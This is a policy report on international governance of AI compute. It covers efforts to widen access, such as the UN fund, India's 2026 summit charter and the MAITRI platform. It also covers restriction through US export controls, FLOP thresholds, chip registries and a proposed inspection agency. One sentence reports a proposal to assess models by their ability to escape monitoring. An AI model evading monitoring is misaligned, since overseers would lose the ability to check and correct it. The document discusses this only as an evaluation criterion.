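The objection about cloud credits is the most serious for compute. Guterres hopes companies will provide services at cost or below the market price, including credits for computing time, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A company that agrees gains likely future customers because, as with government vouchers, a ministry may stay with the provider after its credits run out.

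Some campaigners see this as part of a larger pattern. In a joint statement before the Geneva meeting, reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, two coalitions accused the AI industry of consolidating "neocolonial structures of development". They said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI's figures are lower, at about 76 per cent for five American companies and all Chinese ones together, but they also show concentrated ownership, which donated credits would not change.

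Guterres's proposal has some safeguards. Countries would have to request the donations, which should fit their own strategies, and commercial interests should not dominate the fund's advisory group. These rules protect countries from unwanted donations, but a country could still accept a useful donation and then find it hard to stop relying on it.

A more practical protection would be to limit what credits can be used for. It makes little difference whose chips a country uses to adapt an open model, because that is a single job and the country can run the finished model anywhere. But for a service that farmers use every day, the fund would do better to give cash, so the country could buy its own machines or choose among providers. The fund should also value credits at what the computing costs the donor, not at the list price. Otherwise a company could report a $10 million gift for time on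 chips that would have stood idle.

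## Why did the 2026 summit in India have a working group on AI resources?

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026 and could choose its agenda, so it made access to AI resources one of seven themes. It used "resources" to mean compute, data, models and skilled people. The Indian government argued that a few countries had most of these and that many others, especially in the developing world, could miss out on AI as a result. A working group of more than 30 countries spent 15 weeks producing a voluntary charter and a plan for a sharing platform, though neither seems to have given anyone access to a GPU yet.

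### How the summits moved from safety to access

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced systems. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to its declaration, and several governments then founded AI safety institutes to test new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments set out to connect those institutes, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments.

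By the New Delhi summit, safety was no longer the reason for meeting. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi text still touches on the subject in a section on "secure and trusted AI".

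The change began in Paris in February 2025, at a summit that France chaired jointly with India. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants said they wanted to "advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". They announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to support work on compute, data, models and talent. The summit also raised about $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies to start Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI. Compute was only one possible use for the money, and Current AI's first product, announced in New Delhi a year later, was open hardware for linguistic diversity.

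The United States and Britain refused to join the Paris statement but endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Indian nationalist magazine Organiser, credits India's decision to talk about benefits instead of harms. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States endorsed the declaration because American officials were promoting exports of American chips, cloud services and models, and could accept voluntary co-operation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. Both explanations are probably right, since wider access to AI also means a bigger market for the companies that sell it.

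### The working group

Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant in India's statistics ministry, chaired the Working Group on Democratizing AI Resources, with Egypt and Kenya as co-chairs. Garg used to run the agency behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast, he said the other participants included international organisations and universities. He said how many countries took part but didn't name them.

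The group first met on 6 November 2025, in a 90-minute video call. According to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), 55 minutes were for open discussion, and members then had a week to send written comments. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online guide to the summit, lists a later meeting on 18 and 19 December, which members could join remotely or in the eastern city of Bhubaneswar.

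Garg describes the process as "bottom-up". He says the group did not start from the positions of the leading AI countries, but learned what other countries wanted through bilateral talks and consultations. These countries' main worries were the concentration of compute, data and models, and dependence on infrastructure abroad. However, the Indian government had already identified concentration as the problem in an issue note sent with the invitation to the first meeting. India may have read the other countries correctly, but it had also told them what the discussion was about before they spoke.

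### The issue note

In the note, the Indian government argued mainly that the "uneven concentration" of compute, data, models and talent increased the risk of marginalising many countries, particularly in the Global South (roughly, developing countries). The note contains no figures to support this. According to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, Indian officials later wrote in an article that low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

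The government also argued that wider access would make supply chains more resilient and reduce the risks of concentration. Having data centres in more places does help if a flood or power failure closes one of them. But a new data centre in Nairobi would probably use the same Nvidia chips as existing ones in Virginia, so a chip shortage would affect both.

The environmental argument is weaker. According to the note, shared compute hubs could reduce "carbon concentration in existing clusters". But spreading emissions more evenly doesn't lower the total.

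The note's most ambitious idea is that AI resources could become "shared global Public Goods". India's model for this is its digital public infrastructure, which includes Aadhaar and the payment system UPI. The model works well for software. For example, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026), Ethiopia based its national identity system on MOSIP, an open-source platform that any government can adapt.

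The term "public good" fits compute much less well than it fits free software. Economists call something a public good only if it is neither rival nor excludable, and a GPU is both. India's own programme offers access to more than 38,000 GPUs and charges ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to the country's Press Information Bureau. That is a cheap public service, like a city's water supply, and someone has to pay for every extra user.

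The note ends with three questions for the group:

1. How can international co-operation make AI resources more accessible and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What are practical ways to pool and share AI infrastructure?
3. What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to models and infrastructure?

None of these questions is about how much compute countries have or need, which is where the OECD's experts began. The last question is, in effect, about who will pay.

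### The charter and the words "take note"

The group's main diplomatic result was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Governments describe it in the AI Impact Summit declaration as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems "while respecting national laws". A government that signs the charter therefore expresses support for a policy direction but isn't obliged to act. Garg calls it a "collective commitment" and says it covers what needs to be done, a possible path and the likely obstacles. Neither description includes an amount of compute, a deadline or a sum of money.

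Even so, most governments didn't sign. Kulkarni reported 22 signatory countries in early April 2026, and Singh and Bharadwaj's collection gave a total of 25 countries and international organisations at the end of that month. Both figures are about a quarter of the 92 names under the declaration.

In the declaration, the endorsers only "take note" of the charter, as the G20 did in 2019 with the OECD's recommendations to governments. In 2001, the UN General Assembly decided that "takes note of" in its own resolutions expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The summit was not a UN meeting, but many of the same foreign ministries took part and would have read the phrase the same way.

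The drafters could have used stronger wording than taking note. Governments usually "welcome" a text they like and "endorse" one they accept as their own. Elsewhere in the declaration, they go further and "recognize" that a set of voluntary principles on efficient AI "would guide" them. They "remain committed" only to "advancing our shared aspirations". A government could therefore endorse the declaration without approving any of the charter, and Garg overstates the result when he says that the charter was adopted and is part of the declaration.

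The sentence just before the one about the charter matters more because it states the governments' own position. In it, they recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Including "develop" is a real concession to countries that want to build AI and not only buy it.

But the declaration never uses the word "compute" or mentions concentration, the issue note's main reason for having the group. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) criticised the text for avoiding the fact that a handful of economies and companies have most of the computing power needed for the leading models. The declaration probably omits this because India wanted the United States and China to sign, and most of the compute is in those two countries.

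All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, did not, although Nigeria co-chaired the summit's working group on inclusion. The declaration may have interested countries with large diplomatic services more than those with the least compute, or some African governments may have thought it offered them too little.

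### A sharing platform and a working report

The group's more practical idea was a platform called MAITRI (Multi-stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure). Governments, companies and universities would list the datasets, models, tools, expertise and computing time they were willing to share, so that countries could see what was available and how to get it. Taking part would be voluntary, and countries could adapt the platform to their own needs.

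A catalogue like this could be useful even if nobody bought new chips. The Indian city of Bhubaneswar and a university in Ghana have no easy way to find out about each other's idle machines, so both may rent from a commercial provider instead. But the platform can only share what members contribute, and they would probably contribute data and models first, because they give up nothing by sharing them. The declaration doesn't mention MAITRI, and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, an official list of the summit's results, includes the charter but not the platform.

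The work also led to a report, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*. Its team released a working version on 20 February 2026 and asked for comments over the following months. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) includes a transcript of the launch. Sushant Kumar of Kalpa Impact, which was involved in the research, said there that it had helped the working group think through the subject. Garg said at the same session that the group had looked for ways to make compute cheaper by raising utilisation and reducing transaction costs. He also asked whether compute could become shared infrastructure that supports innovation in the public interest.

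Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, suggested pooling demand. Several small buyers, such as hospitals or charities in different countries, would negotiate with a cloud provider together and get a better price than each could alone. Unlike sharing machines, this works even where the law requires data to stay in the country, because each buyer can still use a data centre at home. But providers give their best discounts to customers who promise to buy a certain amount, so someone has to cover the bill if the members use less than they promised. A foundation or development bank could do that more easily than a small charity.

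Seow was more doubtful about sharing machines across borders. He thought delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical between countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because such delays don't matter for training.

### How much would African countries need?

Shikoh Gitau, the founder of a Kenyan technology company, complained at the launch that people ask for GPUs without saying how many. She estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has about 5 per cent of that.

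Gitau's total for Africa, 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, is surprisingly small. About 285 GPUs could provide it by running for all 8,760 hours of the year. Renting them would cost $7.5 million a year at $3 an hour, the rate paid by the invented country with the crop-disease service. That country needed 635,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of Gitau's total.

Some of her other numbers suggest a much larger need. She said Burundi might want 50 megawatts of GPUs. At about 700 watts each, that is roughly 70,000 GPUs, or 250 times as many as her estimate for all of Africa implies. She also mentioned that Cassava, an African company, was installing 2,000 GPUs, which alone could supply seven times the 2.5 million hours in her estimate. These figures can't all describe the same need, so the estimate probably covers a narrow group of researchers, and the 50 megawatts was perhaps only an illustration.

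Gitau is still right to count compute in GPU-hours, because a donor can't respond to a request for "more compute" but can offer a specific number of hours. She said she had already discussed a donation of 1.5 million GPU-hours with the UN Development Programme in Italy. She also wanted countries to prepare their electricity, staff, data and uses for AI before they bought machines. In her previous work at a development bank, she had seen donated computers that nobody had switched on after three years.

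Other speakers that day agreed that compute shouldn't come first. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that nobody could run a data-centre business in Africa without clear applications to create demand. Even Garg, who had called compute "today's defining barrier" that morning, named access to open models and the skills to use them when a moderator asked him in the afternoon for the single biggest barrier. He said that infrastructure might come with time. This is close to what the UN's scientific panel concluded later in the year, and it suggests that a group on "AI resources" was a better idea than one on compute alone.

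### How the group compares with the OECD's

| | OECD group | India's working group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 61 people in early 2023, mainly from governments, companies and universities | More than 30 countries, plus international organisations and academic partners |
| Aim | Help governments measure and plan their compute | Make compute, data, models and talent more accessible and affordable |
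| Method | Regular expert meetings, interviews, a survey | Consultations and bilateral talks, mostly online |
| Output | A definition of AI compute and a guide for national plans | A voluntary charter and a proposed sharing platform |
| Lifespan | Since 2021, still active | 15 weeks from its first meeting to the summit |

The members of India's group suited its subject better than the OECD group's did, because two African countries helped lead India's group, while the OECD group's 2023 list had no African officials.

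The OECD group had time and data. Fifteen weeks is long enough to negotiate a charter, but not to find out how much compute 30 countries have or work out terms for lending it to each other. If the OECD's cloud data covered the number of chips, MAITRI could use them to show which members had compute to share and which had the least.

### What has happened since February 2026?

At the summit, India's top technology official, S. Krishnan, announced that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. This could be the most valuable promise, because India has GPUs to share. One per cent of its 38,000 GPUs would provide about 3.3 million GPU-hours a year, more than Gitau's estimate for Africa. India also announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, which would make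 sharing easier. But India does not seem to have allocated any computing time to foreign users since.

MAITRI was still at the planning stage in mid-May, when Carnegie India published its podcast with Garg. Over the next few months, he wanted to settle the platform's architecture, choose the first uses, bring in early partners and run some pilot projects. The group had discussed how to handle data across borders but left the details for later.

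It had also left the question of money for later. Garg expected governments, companies, foundations and development institutions each to contribute funds, technical help or staff according to their strengths. He didn't name a donor or an amount, so the third question in the issue note has no real answer yet. The UN's proposed AI fund has the same problem.

The working group also does not seem to have a successor. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and can decide whether to create one. Garg hoped Switzerland would continue with the charter but spoke mainly about its strengths in data governance and privacy, which may suggest that he expected the emphasis to change again.

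### Do such texts lead to anything?

Kulkarni admits that none of the summit's results are binding but calls them "necessary precursors to binding agreements". Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) similarly calls the declaration broad and generic but still significant at a time of rapid progress in AI. Singh and Bharadwaj's collection includes the prediction that the new focus on development will be "difficult to walk back".

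This side has one good example from the history of compute policy, the OECD's vague 2019 promise of a "digital ecosystem". The OECD cited that promise in October 2020 when it proposed its expert group on compute, which began meeting in 2021. An official in Nairobi or Geneva could likewise cite the New Delhi sentence about enabling all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI", for instance to defend a budget request.

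But the summits are evidence that governments can reverse major positions. AI safety was the whole purpose of the series in 2023, and 27 months later the host left it out of the declaration.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that such texts change little. They call the declaration's promises "merely symbolic" and compare them with recent trade agreements, such as those between the United States and India and between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur. Those agreements require governments to change their laws to benefit commercial digital services, but contain no real commitment to transfer technology. The comparison shows that governments can write binding texts when they want a result. Chandrasekhar and Ávila also fear that talk of sharing could do harm if small countries contribute data and open software in good faith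 and large AI companies use them without giving anything back.

The comparison is strong but a little unfair to the summit, because trade agreements take years to negotiate and 90 countries would hardly have accepted binding duties to share compute after 15 weeks of talks. The money announced in New Delhi is better evidence for the argument. Companies promised more than $200 billion of AI investment in India, much of it for data centres, while the group on sharing resources had no budget. The summit may well increase compute in India, but through business deals that don't help Burundi.

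The lasting result of the Bletchley summit was the safety institutes. The British and American governments renamed theirs in 2025 and narrowed their work, but both institutes still test AI models because they have their own staff and money. The chair of India's working group had another full-time job, and its partners could leave after the summit. MAITRI would be more likely to survive the next change of host if a few of the charter's signatories paid for a small permanent office to run it.

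## Why do these bodies work on access more than on restriction?

International bodies mostly measure compute and try to widen access to it, while a few national governments decide who may not have it. None of these bodies seems to have published its reasons for not working on restriction. The most likely reasons are that rival governments can all endorse wider access, and that the governments able to cut off the supply of chips can do so without anyone else's agreement.

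### What governments can do with compute

Compute governance is any public policy that measures, supplies, shares, monitors or restricts compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is practical for four reasons. Compute can be counted, users can be denied access to it, large-scale AI work is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

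Governments can use these properties for visibility (knowing who is developing advanced AI), allocation (influencing who gets compute and for what) and enforcement (making people follow rules). Sastry and colleagues give four examples of each. The table lists them next to the international work.

| | Examples from Sastry and colleagues | International work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public information; compulsory reports by developers and cloud providers; a chip registry; monitoring of workloads that protects privacy | The OECD's cloud data; reporting duties in the EU |
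| Allocation | Support for beneficial AI; redistribution between and within countries; changing the pace of progress; a joint AI megaproject | The OECD's blueprint, EuroHPC, the UN's proposed fund, India's charter and sharing platform |
| Enforcement | Limits on links between chips; remote control through hardware; consent from several parties for risky training; digital enforcement of norms | None of these four |

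The last column is this report's judgement, because Sastry and colleagues did not sort the bodies' work this way. Allocation is the best covered, at least on paper. Visibility is only partly covered, because the OECD's data show where customers can rent chips but not who is training what.

Most of the enforcement ideas would work through the chips themselves. One idea is to let each chip exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of others. A university could then run a small cluster, but nobody could join thousands of chips for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues say that some ideas for governing compute still need basic research, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

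The OECD's experts probably knew that compute could serve these purposes too, since Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, helped draft the OECD blueprint and was later a lead author with Sastry. One contributor's knowledge doesn't show what the whole group discussed, and the blueprint came out a year before the paper. But the two texts probably differ because the OECD was advising governments on planning their own compute, whereas Sastry and colleagues asked how compute could help governments manage AI's risks. In a footnote, they describe the OECD group as one "whose mission is to promote compute access".

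### Chip export controls

The United States does most of the restricting. Its rule of 7 October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, updated the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving office is elsewhere. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeats this requirement.

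Japan and the Netherlands, both US allies, also introduced controls on chip-making equipment in 2023. This matters because their companies make machines that American companies don't.

A single government wrote the most ambitious plan yet for allocating compute among countries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and some model weights would also have needed a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions.

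The rule never took full effect. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The controls on China are no longer a complete ban either. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licensed sales. Among other things, a supplier may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to U.S. customers, and the buyer must screen remote users.

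Two further changes took effect on 19 November 2026:

- Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- They also need one to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with headquarters in the United States.

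The first change deals with renting, which the earlier rules on shipments largely did not cover. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could repeat the pretraining of Beam in about six months, but would need 14 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

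Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings. A customer could still rent a little computing power from each of several unconnected sites, but training one large model across them would be difficult.

Whether the controls work is still disputed. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that the controls would push China to become independent in chips sooner, and the reply that China was working towards this long before 2022. China retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chip-making. LineShine shows that China can now build a very fast supercomputer with its own chips, but the machine's weaker result on the mixed-precision test suggests that the controls still have some effect on AI.

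### Exporters, importers and the promise of access

In February 2026 the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which aims for all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Nine months later the United States imposed new licence requirements on five developing or middle-sized economies.

American officials would probably see no contradiction between promoting access to American technology and restricting it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government says it is committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. It presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) also describes the rule as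 closing a loophole that Chinese firms had used.

The importing states have responded cautiously. Malaysia's government, which has seen the country attract nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, told operators to comply with the US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He then told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effects because tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake, according to the newspaper's *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

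Singapore mainly defended its reputation. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details with American officials. Neither government has much leverage, because the data centres are worth little without American-designed chips.

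The exemption for American companies affects what kind of access these countries get. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian university or cloud company needs one. Malaysia can therefore gain more compute on its territory while finding it harder to own any. Having compute in the country is enough to "adopt and deploy" AI, but owning it matters more to a country that wants to develop AI independently. How much harder ownership becomes depends on how many licences the United States grants and how quickly, which nobody can know yet.

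The conflict is much less serious for small programmes. The invented country with the crop-disease service needed 635,000 GPU-hours a year. That is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP on H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from controls, so a government could in principle restrict the largest clusters and still support everything the UN's proposed fund would pay for.

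American rules do not fully separate the two, however. The arms-embargo group includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. If the fund bought advanced GPUs for South Sudan, the supplier would need an American licence. Renting GPUs abroad would be easier, since South Sudan is unlikely to need as many as 750 H100s soon.

### Thresholds for training compute

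Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

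The United States set a higher threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might still be dangerous. Companies also had to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

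A compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is indicative of a model's capabilities and risks, and that it doesn't need to be measured again after every round of fine-tuning. A threshold also spares small developers, who rarely come near it.

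It is harder to tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold when its training compute is close to it. Beam's pretraining used roughly a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but was followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs. If these were the same kind of GPU as in pretraining and averaged more than 11 per cent of their peak speed, the total would be above the threshold. The total also depends on whether the count includes GPUs that only ran the model and did not update it.

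### What Kaplan's figures mean for thresholds

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that training most of that year's Claude models, including some leading ones, took under 10²⁶ operations each, which gave critics of thresholds new evidence. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

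*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal about how AI companies could slow themselves down, so applying it to legal thresholds is an inference. The inference is fairly direct, since a threshold of 10²⁶ applied to each model would miss most of the year's Claude models.

A 10²⁶ threshold would catch some leading models. Epoch AI's highest estimate, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. Some Claude models may also be above the threshold, since Kaplan said only that "most" are below it. But a regulator relying on the threshold alone could examine one company's model and ignore an equally capable one from a competitor. Outsiders often can't check whether a model crosses the threshold, because about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many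 of the newest, have no compute figure.

The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ works better for now, because many of Anthropic's models may still be above it. Anthropic hasn't said how far below 10²⁶ they were.

Both thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. If it falls threefold a year, the figure would be about 4 × 10²⁴. Both are below the European threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns for this reason that such definitions may not last.

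Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to include every efficient new model would also include many harmless ones. It makes more sense for regulators to use compute as a first filter when choosing which models to test, while remaining free to add others. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan himself wants to judge finished models by their capabilities, their ability to escape monitoring and how far AI takes part in building its successors. These criteria are closer than FLOP to what regulators care about, but much harder to measure.

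### Why the work is divided this way

The sources directly support only part of the explanation. The OECD's group had a mandate to improve measurement and ran into commercial secrecy, and the American government openly opposes global governance of AI. These facts do not show that the OECD or UN decided to leave restriction to others. The rest of the explanation has to be inferred from how the bodies work.

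The need for consensus probably explains much of the focus on access. The OECD acts by consensus, so the United States could block any advice that limited American exports. At the UN, a limit on training would mean little unless both the United States and China accepted it, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Access is easier to agree on because governments can endorse it without giving anything up, as many did in New Delhi.

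The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls shows how requiring consensus can weaken a body that does restrict technology. Russia is a member and every member has a veto, so members have found it very difficult to agree on new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have increasingly made their own rules and co-ordinated them informally.

The United States can restrict access to compute on its own because the supply chain is so concentrated. Its export law applies even to chips made abroad if they depend on American technology, so it can block a sale from Taiwan to China. It therefore has little reason to submit its export controls to a vote at the UN. A poor country that wants more compute can't order anyone to sell it GPUs cheaply, so it has good reason to raise the matter there.

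The bodies also lack the staff to enforce anything. Neither the OECD's volunteer experts nor the UN's scientific panel can enter a data centre. But the lack of staff is as much a result of the division as a cause of it, because governments could hire inspectors if they agreed on what to inspect.

Another possible reason is that most governments don't think restriction is needed. A country with no AI chips has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on limiting the largest training runs, and may suspect that the limits would keep it permanently behind.

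The EU is the main exception. It has binding laws and a regulator that can fine companies, and its AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU. It can impose restrictions because its members had already given it the power to make common laws for a shared market, a power no government has offered the OECD or the UN.

### Registries, limits and their objections

Some researchers still want international restrictions. The most modest proposal is a registry of AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues list as an example. Each chip would have an identity number, and manufacturers and buyers would report every transfer, so governments could see where large numbers of chips were accumulating.

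A chip registry would have to be almost complete to rule out a secret project. One H100 running for a year at 30 per cent utilisation does about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 10,600 of them, or 0.07 per cent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026. They would use around 7 megawatts plus cooling, which is much easier to hide than a 100-megawatt site. A real project would need more chips for experiments and failed runs, but five times as many would still be only about a third of one per cent of the stock.

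Millions of unregistered chips are also already in use, and China could keep its own production out of the system. Spies would target the registry because it would show where every country's and company's compute was. A registry couldn't prove that nobody is cheating, but it would make a secret project slower and riskier and help governments enforce their existing export controls.

A second proposal is an agreed limit on training that no one could exceed without permission. Sastry and colleagues suggest it could be enforced by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. Governments would monitor large clusters and leave small ones alone.

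Plan A, a proposal in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, assumes that only monitored clusters could use them. It therefore depends on small clusters being too weak to produce dangerous models. In a post about the plan, the user backslashN worried about Kaplan's figures because, if leading models need less compute than the plan assumes, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that any pause could not last as long as planned.

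Vladimir Nesov, a third user, disputed how bad the news was. He argued that the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities is what matters, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In his example, if a model first took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods then made training three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need 10²⁶. His numbers are guesses, but the point is sound for a limit that lasts a year or two, though less reassuring for a permanent one.

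The companies have also proposed limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing them on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Each company would commit not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A loss limit would also account for better algorithms, which compute limits miss.

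Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. The limit would also be voluntary, and companies measure loss on different data, so their results aren't directly comparable.

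Anthropic has also started to publish how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be the closest thing so far to compute inspectors, but they would be working at the invitation of a private company.

### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

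The most ambitious proposal is an international agency that would inspect data centres as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023, for AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. The UN's Advisory Body considered an agency in 2024 but did not recommend one for the time being. It left open whether governments might need a stronger institution if the risks grew.

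Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing compute with uranium. Each is a physical input to a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses. Processing either on a large scale takes conspicuous buildings and rare equipment, and inspectors can count both.

Inspectors can judge uranium by its physical state much more easily than they can judge a GPU. Most power stations use uranium enriched to around 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. A GPU that has trained a dangerous model looks exactly like one that has forecast the weather, so inspectors would need access to software and records, which companies consider their most valuable secrets.

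The amount of compute needed also changes. Physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb takes, so the IAEA can use the same quantities for decades, whereas an AI agency would have to revise its limits almost every year. A trained model, unlike a warhead, costs almost nothing to copy, so counting chips does little good once a secret training run has succeeded and the weights have leaked.

An agreement on the most advanced AI would also be much harder politically than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons and mainly limits everyone else. It would have to limit the United States and China first, because they have the companies that could break it. The two countries are rivals, though they have some common interest in such an agreement. Rivalry doesn't make one impossible, since American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the nuclear treaty in the middle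 of the Cold War.

The nuclear treaty also combined restriction with access. It promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and the IAEA still provides that help. An AI agency could similarly offer computing time to countries that accepted monitoring of their large data centres. This might interest Malaysia, which wants chips and has large data centres to inspect. It would do little to persuade the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute.
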